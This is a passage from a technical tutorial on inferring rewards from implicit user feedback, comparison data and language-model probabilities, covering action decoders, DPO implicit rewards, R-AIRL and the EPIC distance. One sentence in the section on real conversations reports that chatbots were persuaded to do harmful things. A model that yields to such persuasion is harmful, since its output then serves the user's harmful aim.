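These results are good evidence that a single reward formula can serve some groups badly, but weaker evidence that the action decoder would serve real readers well. The researchers estimated which posts each group enjoyed partly from the reaction counts, and the simulated feedback depended only on the reader group and the reward, as the method assumes.

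### Feedback in words

Zhang and colleagues (2024) also tested inverse-gap weighting on written reactions. They took 20,000 questions that people had asked chatbots and generated five answers to each, a good one from a 32-billion-parameter model and four bad ones from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model then wrote a reaction to each answer in the role of the user. They trained the decoder on 10,000 of the questions and used the rest to train a policy that picked one of the five answers. The policy improved, and the average decoded reward stayed below the true one, as expected from the theory.

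Simulated users make this an easy test in several ways. The simulator's prompt included both the user's satisfaction and the answer, so a reaction could mention details of the answer. Those details would help the decoder identify the answer without learning anything about satisfaction. The decoder was a language model prompted to judge whether the feedback was consistent with the answer. It could already interpret "thank you", so the test doesn't show that the method can work out unfamiliar signals. The policy could also succeed by learning to recognise the large model's writing.

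Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) show in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* that learning from informative language feedback can be exponentially faster than learning from numerical rewards. But according to Zhang and colleagues (2026), this guarantee assumes a reliable way to verify the feedback.

### Interactions with several steps

A chatbot may ask a clarifying question, look something up and then answer, while the user reacts only at the end. Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the action decoder to this case, with a single hidden reward that depends on the last state and action.

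The decoder now needs random actions in every state where the interaction might end, and some of these states are hard to reach. For each one, the algorithm trains a policy solely to reach it. If even this policy rarely succeeds, the algorithm drops the state, which has little effect because no policy would spend much time there. For each remaining state, the algorithm repeatedly goes there and takes a random last action, then trains a separate decoder on the feedback.

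In some states, all actions are equally good or bad. For example, a chatbot that has completely misunderstood a request may annoy the user whatever it says next. The algorithm can detect such a state because the decoder's probabilities stay at $1/K$, but the designer has to supply the state's value so that the policy can learn whether to head for it or avoid it. When the probabilities are only moderately far from $1/K$, the algorithm blends this value with the ramp so that small errors in $q$ don't cause large jumps in the reward.

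The designer can supply only one value for all these states, and it can't be right both for a dead end and for a state where the user will be happy with anything. The guarantee also doesn't cover states where some actions are only slightly better than others.

The regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, and a rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the algorithm drops states that no policy reaches in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of interactions. This adds at most about $\varepsilon T$ to the regret. Collecting $N$ examples in a state that is barely common enough to keep takes about $N/\varepsilon$ interactions, and decoder errors add about $T/\sqrt N$ to the regret. If $\varepsilon=T^{-1/4}$ and $N=\sqrt T$, all three terms are of order $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, the regret is about 32,000 for a million interactions, compared with 10,000 in the single-step case. Zhang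 and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could achieve lower regret.

The test simulation had three steps and five actions. In each of the first two steps, one action kept the system on the right path 90% of the time, and the others did so 10% of the time. If the system was still on the right path at the third step, the same action earned the final reward 90% of the time. The feedback was the reward in 70% of interactions and its opposite in the rest. The algorithm was given the type of each interaction but not what the feedback meant. The best possible policy earns $0.9^3=0.729$ on average, and random actions earn about 0.02. After 40,000 interactions, the algorithm earned about 0.7.

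In a second test, on about 3,700 dialogues about booking restaurants and films, the system chose a clarifying question and then a booking. Its average reward reached 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. A language model generated the incorrect options, which lacked detail or contained inaccurate information, so they may have been easier to spot than a real system's mistakes. The theory also assumes that the next state doesn't depend on the user, but in a real conversation it includes the user's reply.

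### Reactions in real conversations

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two collections of real conversations. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare.

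This feedback is hard to extract automatically. Given whole conversations, a language model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Praise also doesn't always follow an answer that a developer would want to encourage. In LMSYS, it often came from users who had persuaded the chatbot to do something harmful. These users may have been satisfied, so even a perfect reward decoder would count their reactions as rewards.

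Liu and colleagues then trained small models on new answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. For some of these answers, the prompt also included the user's complaint about the original answer. The table shows the scores of one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, after training on WildChat data. MT-Bench has short questions that people wrote for testing, and WildBench has longer, harder ones from real users.

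| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same prompts, with the complaint visible | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

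Kleine Buening and colleagues, who use the log ratio described in the previous section, got more consistent results on real conversations. Their method raised four models' scores on a test of answer quality by 0.9 to 8.2 points, but the model with the largest gain lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

Another problem is that a user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but one who doesn't may be just as satisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) assumes that users copy an answer only if they both like it and are inclined to copy it. Suppose users like half of all answers, and copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chatty ones. There is then a 17% chance that the user liked an uncopied factual answer, and a 49% chance for an uncopied chatty one.

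The method estimates how much the user liked each answer and how inclined they were to copy it. The researchers tested it on datasets with explicit ratings by hiding the negative labels and some of the positive ones. On a safety dataset, the resulting reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated silence as dislike. On a helpfulness dataset, the figures were 31% and 12%.

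Copying alone can't separate the two causes, however. If users copy 40% of the answers of some kind, they may like half of them and copy 80% of the ones they like, or like 80% and copy half of the ones they like. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, but they assume that the estimated probabilities are already correct. Uneven copying would also mislead an action decoder. If users liked factual and chatty answers equally but copied factual ones more often, a copy would still help to identify a factual answer. This violates the assumption that the action affects feedback only through the reward.

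Users can also be wrong about the outcome. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the attempts a judge had accepted during the day. One judge was a separate model that read the simulated user's reaction. An early version misclassified polite messages from users who had given up as signs of success, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes, but the models then slowly got worse, apparently because clear verdicts were too scarce.

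In one customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the system had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the system for. Across 97 two-week runs on a simulated shopping site, runs with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to have worse final results (rank correlation −0.81).

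Reactions are more useful when users can see what happened. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses each user message to score what the system did just before it. The score is 1 if the user confirms something or supplies requested information, −1 if they challenge a proposal or ask for clarification, and 0 if the reply is vague. The method adds these scores to a reward for completing the task, which a program verifies at the end, so it needs reactions only to work out which steps helped.

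Average success across nine sets of customer-service tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The gains were largest in telecom support, where users often carry out an instruction on their own phone and report whether it worked. On one telecom benchmark, the larger model's success rate rose from 26% to 84%. In single runs with the smaller model, assigning each reaction to the wrong step or randomising its sign removed the benefit, so both the content and the timing of the reactions mattered. The users were again simulated, and the simulator privately labelled each of its own reactions, which real users don't do.

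### Failures and their visible signs

An analyst can detect most of the failures in this table without knowing the true reward. Detecting the last two requires a small sample of verified outcomes or direct ratings.

| Failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The analyst trains the decoder on a good policy's log without weights | The actions that the system takes most often never earn a decoded reward |
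| A few rare interactions have most of the weight | Decoded rewards change a lot when the analyst retrains on a different sample of the log |
| The decoder has memorised its training data | Decoded rewards are much higher on the training data than on new interactions |
| Feedback reveals the action directly | With random actions and two reward values, accuracy on new interactions exceeds $2/K$ |
| Strong dislike counts as a reward | Dislikes or complaints rise along with the decoded reward, or the policy keeps switching between two kinds of content |
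| The threshold is too high or the feedback too noisy | Decoded rewards are close to zero everywhere, although reactions clearly differ between actions |
| All actions are equally good or bad | The decoder's probabilities stay close to $1/K$ for any feedback |
| Users thank the system for failures | Verified outcomes show many failures among the interactions that earned a reward |
| Users react more often to some kinds of answer | Reaction rates and direct ratings rank the kinds of answer differently |

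## Reward models from comparisons and rewards implicit in language models

Developers can ask people which of two outputs is better instead of inferring their preferences from clicks and replies. A rater's answer is a choice between two actions, so we can infer a reward from it much as we did from a user's taps. The rater is the actor, the prompt is the context $x$, and the two outputs, $a$ and $b$, are the available actions.

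### The Bradley-Terry model

With two options and a temperature of 1, the softmax rule becomes

$$P(a\text{ beats }b\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,a)}}{e^{R(x,a)}+e^{R(x,b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,a)-R(x,b))}}=\sigma\big(R(x,a)-R(x,b)\big).$$

The second step divides the top and bottom by $e^{R(x,a)}$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. Two outputs with equal reward each win half the time, an output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time.

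We can test the model by checking whether comparisons are consistent. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1. In the model, log-odds are differences in reward, so they add and the odds multiply. Raters should then prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results. The raters may be judging different qualities in different pairs.

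To build an explicit reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a linear function that turns its internal representation of the prompt and output into one number. They then choose the parameters $\theta$ that make the raters' choices most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(x,a^+)-R_\theta(x,a^-)\big)\Big],$$

where $a^+$ is the output that the rater preferred and $a^-$ is the other one. If the model currently scores the winner at 0.5 and the loser at 1.5, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The next update pushes the two scores in the right direction with a weight of 0.73, the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. If the winner were already ahead by 3, the weight would be only 0.05.

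Adding the same amount to every output for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

Even a perfect reward model can't predict every comparison, because raters sometimes disagree. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare summaries from two systems of similar quality, and pairs of raters agreed 65% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard, each rater picked the better summary about 77% of the time, and a model that knew the true reward would match a rater's choices only that often. For two systems with a clearer difference in quality, raters agreed 87% of the time, so under the same assumption the model would match a rater's choices about 93% of the time.

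### The reward in the probabilities

Developers normally use a reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. They also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the same model before this training. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[R(x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big].$$

The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

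$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{R(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$R(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this expression into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same.

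The first term in the formula for $R$ is the implicit reward. It differs from the full reward by $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every output for a given prompt. If the reference policy is uniform, the formula is the same as the earlier inversion of the softmax rule, with $\beta$ as the temperature.

Rafailov and colleagues use this formula to train the policy without a separate reward model. The Bradley-Terry model needs only differences in reward, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and they can put the policy's own probabilities into the loss:

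$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" proves that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent any reward in this way, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

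Here is an example with $\beta=0.1$:

| Output | Log-probability, trained model | Log-probability, reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −42 | −45 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | −40 | −39 | −1 | −0.1 |

The trained model is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely to produce B as A, but A has the higher implicit reward because the implicit reward measures how training changed this ratio. Before training, the model was $e^6\approx 400$ times as likely to produce B, perhaps because B is a more ordinary sentence, and training reduced the ratio by a factor of 55. The resulting reward gap of 0.4 implies that a rater would prefer A with probability $\sigma(0.4)=0.60$.

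The calculation requires the right reference policy. Using another model that gives both outputs a log-probability of −43 would make the rewards 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, which reverses the ranking. A wrong $\beta$ matters less because it changes the size of the gap but not the ranking. At $\beta=0.5$, the gap would be 2.0 and A's probability of winning would be 0.88.

One can calculate an implicit reward from almost any two language models, even if neither was trained on comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, given the penalty for moving away from the reference. This optimality is therefore no evidence that the model's developers wanted what the reward measures.

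### Explicit and implicit reward models

DPO trains language models well. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, people preferred its summaries to those from ordinary reinforcement learning 58% of the time. But a model can write good summaries and still be poor at scoring summaries written by others. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same loss, so only the formula for the reward differed.

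In their simplest experiment, the prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and the training data always preferred those that agreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had almost completely reversed the preference.

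The proposed explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. If we hold the model's internal representations fixed, one training step changes the explicit reward of a new output in proportion to

$$h\cdot(h^+-h^-),$$

where $h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the representations of the new output, the winner and the loser. A paraphrase of the winner usually has a similar representation, so its reward rises too. An implicit reward can rise only if the output becomes more probable, and synonyms compete for the same probability.

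Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 10% and "Nope" 10%. A rater prefers "Yes" to "No", and a training step multiplies the probability of "Yes" by 2.7, divides that of "No" by 2.7 and rescales all four to sum to 1. "Sure" drops to 17% and "Nope" to 6%. At $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward is 0.04 for "Yes", −0.16 for "No" and −0.06 for both "Sure" and "Nope". Training has lowered the reward of "Sure", a synonym of "Yes", as much as that of "Nope", so the implicit reward doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement in words outside the comparison.

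Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-token answers and fixed representations. With longer answers, the competition between words can also reverse the ranking, as in the experiment. In larger tests, they trained all the parameters of six language models, which ranged in size from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward model picked the better output.

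| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

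The implicit models did worse when the task was familiar but the wording was new. After training on chat, however, they were 10 points better on mathematics and code, so reliance on wording can't be the only difference between the two kinds of model. The researchers leave the reason for this advantage to future work.

They also tested the rival explanation that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit models recognised 99.3% of new examples correctly, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but could not produce any correct routes.

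This is possible because the implicit reward depends on relative changes in probability. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to one in 100 million, the route's reward at $\beta=0.1$ rises by 0.23, but the model will still almost never produce it.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark with diverse preferences, shows a similar gap. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 55.4 on average, while an explicit reward model of the same size scored 70.0. The two models had different training data, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the reward formula itself matters.

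### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Rewards for language models can come from demonstrations as well as comparisons. Developers often have demonstrations, such as good answers to a set of prompts, and use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give each token of the demonstrations a high probability. This is behaviour cloning, and Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that it is also a special case of IQ-Learn, the inverse reinforcement learning method that fits $Q$ directly.

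Let $x_t$ be the text so far and $a_t$ the next token, with $\gamma=\lambda=1$. If there is no penalty on the reward's size, IQ-Learn maximises the following quantity over the demonstrations:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\big(Q(x_t,a_t)-V(x_{t+1})\big)-V(x_0)\Big].$$

By the soft Bellman equation, each term in the sum is the reward of one token. Adding and subtracting $V(x_t)$ splits that term into two parts:

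$$Q(x_t,a_t)-V(x_{t+1})=\underbrace{Q(x_t,a_t)-V(x_t)}_{\log\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}+V(x_t)-V(x_{t+1}).$$

When we sum over the whole text, the differences in $V$ cancel except for $V(x_0)$, because the value of a finished text is zero. The last term of the objective cancels $V(x_0)$, leaving the sum of $\log\pi(a_t\mid x_t)$, which is the objective that supervised fine-tuning maximises.

The equivalence doesn't give a unique reward. A token's log-probability equals its reward plus a potential-shaping term, $V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)$, and many choices of $V$ fit the same fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy, but that proof assumes a penalty strong enough to single out one reward, which the equivalence does not assume.

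Since shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, one could use the log-probability itself as a reward for each token. Log-probabilities are never positive, however, so every extra token would cost something and training would favour short answers. The researchers therefore subtract the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(x_t,a_t)=\log\pi_{\text{final}}(a_t\mid x_t)-\log\pi_{\text{halfway}}(a_t\mid x_t).$$

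This is the implicit reward with $\beta=1$ and the copy from halfway through fine-tuning as the reference. It is positive for tokens that became more probable in the second half.

In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. The researchers changed the calculation from 5 × 1.2 × 10 to 5 × 2.2 × 10. The reward for the incorrect "2" was low, while most other tokens kept about the same reward.

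They then used these rewards to train four fine-tuned models further by reinforcement learning, with the same 100,000 prompts. GPT-4o judged the new answers against those the models gave before this training. The table shows the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where 50% would mean no improvement.

| Model | Reward for each token | Same total reward, given at the end | Without the halfway copy |
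|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

On two easier sets of prompts, the full method won 57% to 67% of comparisons. Rewarding individual tokens made a large difference only for Mistral, but all four models got worse on this test without the halfway copy. One explanation from the theory is that, under the maximum-entropy model, the fine-tuned policy is already optimal for its own log-probabilities, so further training on them adds nothing. The useful information seems to come from the change between the two copies, so the experiments support a reward based on that change more than they support the equivalence.

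### Credit for tokens and turns

An output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how developers use this sum to reward individual steps when they have labels only for whole outputs. The labels constrain only the total, so an implicit reward of 0.3 could come from one token or be spread over many.

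In practice, the division can change considerably during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which the weights given to each token were learned. Only 34% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, reduce this noise by giving credit to whole turns of a conversation. Besides the chatbot, they train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, as an implicit reward model. They add up $\beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over all the chatbot's tokens and train $\pi_\phi$ so that the logistic function of this total predicts the conversation's final score, which lies between 0 and 1. The reward for a turn is the sum over that turn's tokens alone.

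The size of these rewards fluctuates during training, even when the ranking of turns is stable. A normalised version therefore uses them only to divide up the final score:

$$\tilde r_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\eta}}\times\text{final score},$$

where $r_k$ is the implicit reward of turn $k$ and $\eta$ controls how evenly the turns share the score. If three turns have implicit rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the final score is 0.8 and $\eta=1$, they receive 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17.

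The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with simulated users on three tasks. It had to tutor a student by solving a mathematics problem that the student described incompletely, help a user write a document they had in mind, and ask a patient about symptoms before making a diagnosis. These results are from one of the three training algorithms they tried.

| How the method divides credit | Tutoring accuracy | Similarity to the intended document | Diagnosis score |
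|---|---|---|---|
| Final score for every token | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Another language model judges each turn | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Implicit reward for each token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Implicit reward for each turn | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Normalised reward for each turn | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Wang and colleagues report a 34% improvement in tutoring over giving every token the final score, on a measure that combines accuracy with a penalty for long replies. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, and more than half of the 34% improvement came from shorter replies.

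To check whether the turn rewards made sense, three experts marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The two versions of the method matched 47 and 48 of these 64 choices, while random guessing would be expected to match 16. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58. The implicit rewards therefore contain information about which turns helped, but a developer who can afford to run a strong general-purpose model throughout training can identify those turns more accurately.

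### Rewards from expert reasoning

Another approach learns a separate reward model from worked solutions. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt AIRL, which trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's. With written reasoning, such a classifier might just learn to recognise the expert's style. Their method, R-AIRL, changes what the classifier has to tell apart:

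- The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the learner's solutions that reach the same answer.
- The negative examples are the learner's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors.

Both groups now contain text from the expert and the learner, so style is less useful for telling the groups apart. The classifier estimates the probability $D$ that a token belongs to a positive example, and the token's reward is the log-odds, $\log D-\log(1-D)$. The learner trains on the average reward of its solutions, and updates alternate between the classifier and the learner.

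The researchers compared training the classifier on only the last token, on every fifteenth token and on every token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions.

| Training signal | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| R-AIRL, last token | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| R-AIRL, every fifteenth token | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
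| R-AIRL, every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| Reward for a correct answer | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

The best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning by about 14 to 16 points here. On questions from medicine and other academic subjects, its largest gain was 2.5 points, and with Llama it did worse than fine-tuning. A direct reward for correct answers did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

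The method of Fanconi and colleagues compares the learner's answer with the expert's, which works much like an external verifier, although they describe the method as not needing one. In a test with a smaller model, this comparison raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. The deliberate errors hardly changed accuracy, though they made the reward a better guide to which solutions were correct. Most of the improvement in training therefore came from knowing the expert's final answer.

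The learned reward is also useful after training. When the researchers generated 16 solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest reward, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17 points, was for the Qwen model that had done badly with a reward for every token, but its accuracy still reached only 56%.

They also tried to use the reward to find mistakes, by inserting one error into a correct solution and looking for the sharpest drop in reward. At best, this located 86% of errors to within seven tokens, but chance alone would locate 56%. The results are more impressive on a stricter test, where the best model located 66% of errors to within one token, compared with 12% by chance. The inserted errors were changed numbers and arithmetic signs, much like those used to train the classifier, so the test doesn't show how well the method would find unfamiliar mistakes.

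### Which data to collect

An explicit reward model is usually the safer choice for scoring outputs with unfamiliar wording, for example when ranking answers from several language models. An implicit reward is convenient for a developer who has already trained a model with DPO and kept the reference model. Computing it requires the output's probability under both models, so it isn't available if a provider withholds these probabilities. Developers can easily test either kind by paraphrasing both outputs in some held-out comparisons and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

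The R-AIRL experiments show that if a program can verify the final result, it makes sense to use that result as the reward. Turn-level implicit rewards can then help with long conversations, where one score at the end gives little information about which replies were useful.

Demonstrations suit tasks that are easier to perform than to define, such as acrobatic movements by a robot (Sun and van der Schaar's example). But a set of good demonstrations contains no bad behaviour to compare them with, so the method needs another source of contrast. R-AIRL uses wrong answers and deliberate errors, while Li and colleagues use a less trained copy of the model. In open-ended writing, two good answers rarely match, so agreement with an expert's answer can't separate good attempts from bad ones. If raters can recognise good writing, their time is probably better spent on comparisons.

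## Reading out a decoder's reward and comparing it with a known one

An action decoder can be as accurate as the data allow and still lead to the wrong reward. For example, a user who replays only the videos he dislikes can leave the same record as a user with opposite tastes who replays only the videos she likes. Feedback that identifies each video directly makes the decoder more accurate but contains no information about what the user liked.

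To find out which reward a decoder encodes, we have to calculate it from the decoder's probabilities. We can then compare it with a reward we know, for example in a simulation whose designers set the reward.

### From two probabilities to a reward

For random actions, the formula that Zhang and colleagues prove makes $q$ an action's share of all successes or of all failures. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the decoder's outputs for one action after the two kinds of feedback, and let $C$ be the sum of $R$ over the $K$ actions. Then

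$$q_1=\frac{R}{C},\qquad q_0=\frac{1-R}{K-C}.$$

The first equation gives $R=Cq_1$. Substituting this into the second gives $1-Cq_1=Kq_0-Cq_0$, and therefore

$$C=\frac{1-Kq_0}{q_1-q_0},\qquad R=C\,q_1.$$

This read-out follows from the published formula and relies on the same assumptions: random actions, a reward of 0 or 1, and feedback that reveals the reward with certainty. In the five-video example, a user likes the first video 90% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. For the first video, $q_1=0.692$ and $q_0=0.027$ give $C=0.865/0.665=1.3$ and $R=0.9$. For any other video, $q_1=0.077$ and $q_0=0.243$ give the same $C$ and $R=0.1$.

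Every action should give the same $C$, and $C/K$ should equal the share of random actions that received the first kind of feedback, here 26%. If either check fails, the decoder's probabilities are inaccurate or the actions weren't random. The values may still be wrong even if both checks pass, because noisy feedback and weaker preferences look the same in the read-out.

When the feedback is images or text, we first have to sort the reactions into two kinds. The formula implies that for a given user, every reaction leads to one of two lists of probabilities. An analyst can keep the context fixed, run the decoder on many reactions and see whether the outputs form two groups. Many outputs between the groups suggest that the feedback is noisy or that the reward has more than two values.

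The formula doesn't determine which kind of feedback is the good one. Swapping $q_1$ and $q_0$ for the first video gives $C=3.7$ and $R=0.1$, and in general the swap turns $R$ into $1-R$. Zhang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that $C$ is less than $K/2$, which here rules out 3.7. A few direct ratings would also resolve it, even for a user who likes most videos.

When $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal, the fraction for $C$ becomes zero divided by zero. This happens when an action has exactly average reward, because neither kind of feedback makes it more or less likely. Near that point, small errors in $q$ have large effects on the estimated reward. Suppose the expected rewards are 0.9, 0.28, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, which again add up to 1.3. For the second video, $q_1=0.215$ and $q_0=0.195$. An error of 0.005 in $q_0$ changes its estimated reward from 0.28 to either 0.03 or 0.43, depending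 on the error's direction. The same error for the first video changes its estimate by only 0.02. Calculating $C$ from the action whose two outputs differ most, and using that value for all the actions, avoids this problem. If all the actions are equally good, no such action exists and their rewards can't be read out.

### Mistaking the decoder for a policy

The decoder's outputs are probabilities of actions, so it is tempting to treat them as an actor's policy and apply the softmax inversion from inverse reinforcement learning. But the app chose the videos at random, and $q$ describes what we can infer about that choice afterwards. At $\lambda=1$, the inversion takes $\log q$ as the reward, up to a constant. After a success,

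$$\log q_1=\log R-\log C,$$

so the inversion returns $\log R$ instead of $R$. It puts the first video $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$ ahead of the others, when the true gap is 0.8. After a failure it returns $\log(1-R)$, which puts the first video 2.2 behind.

The misreading is easy to miss because the options are still ranked correctly after a success. Adjusting the temperature can't fix it, because that multiplies every gap between values by the same number. For three videos with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the two gaps of 0.4 become 0.59 and 1.61. A system that maximised these values would choose the middle video over an even chance of the best or the worst, although both choices have an expected reward of 0.5.

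### Removing harmless differences

To compare a learned reward with a known one, researchers remove the parts of each that don't affect behaviour, rescale what remains and then measure the distance between them. Subtracting one reward from the other without these steps is a poor way to compare them, because doubling a reward changes its numbers but no decisions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also points out that two tiny rewards can be almost equal numerically and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

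Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$\tilde R(x,a,x')=R(x,a,x')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(x',A,X')-R(x,A,X')-\gamma R(X,A,X')\big],$$

where $X$, $A$ and $X'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. A potential $\Phi(x)$ lowers the reward for leaving $x$, but it lowers the average reward for leaving $x$ by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels it. The term for $x'$ does the same for the potential the actor gains on arrival. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, the EPIC distance is

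$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Rewards A and B from the two-state example produce the same policy, but their correlation is −0.61 before the adjustment. After the adjustment, both give −0.69 for staying in state 1, 0.69 for leaving it, 0.69 for staying in state 2 and −0.69 for leaving it, so their EPIC distance is 0.

Opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and unrelated rewards, which have a correlation of 0, have a distance of 0.71. A distance of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28, so it is a weaker match than it may sound.

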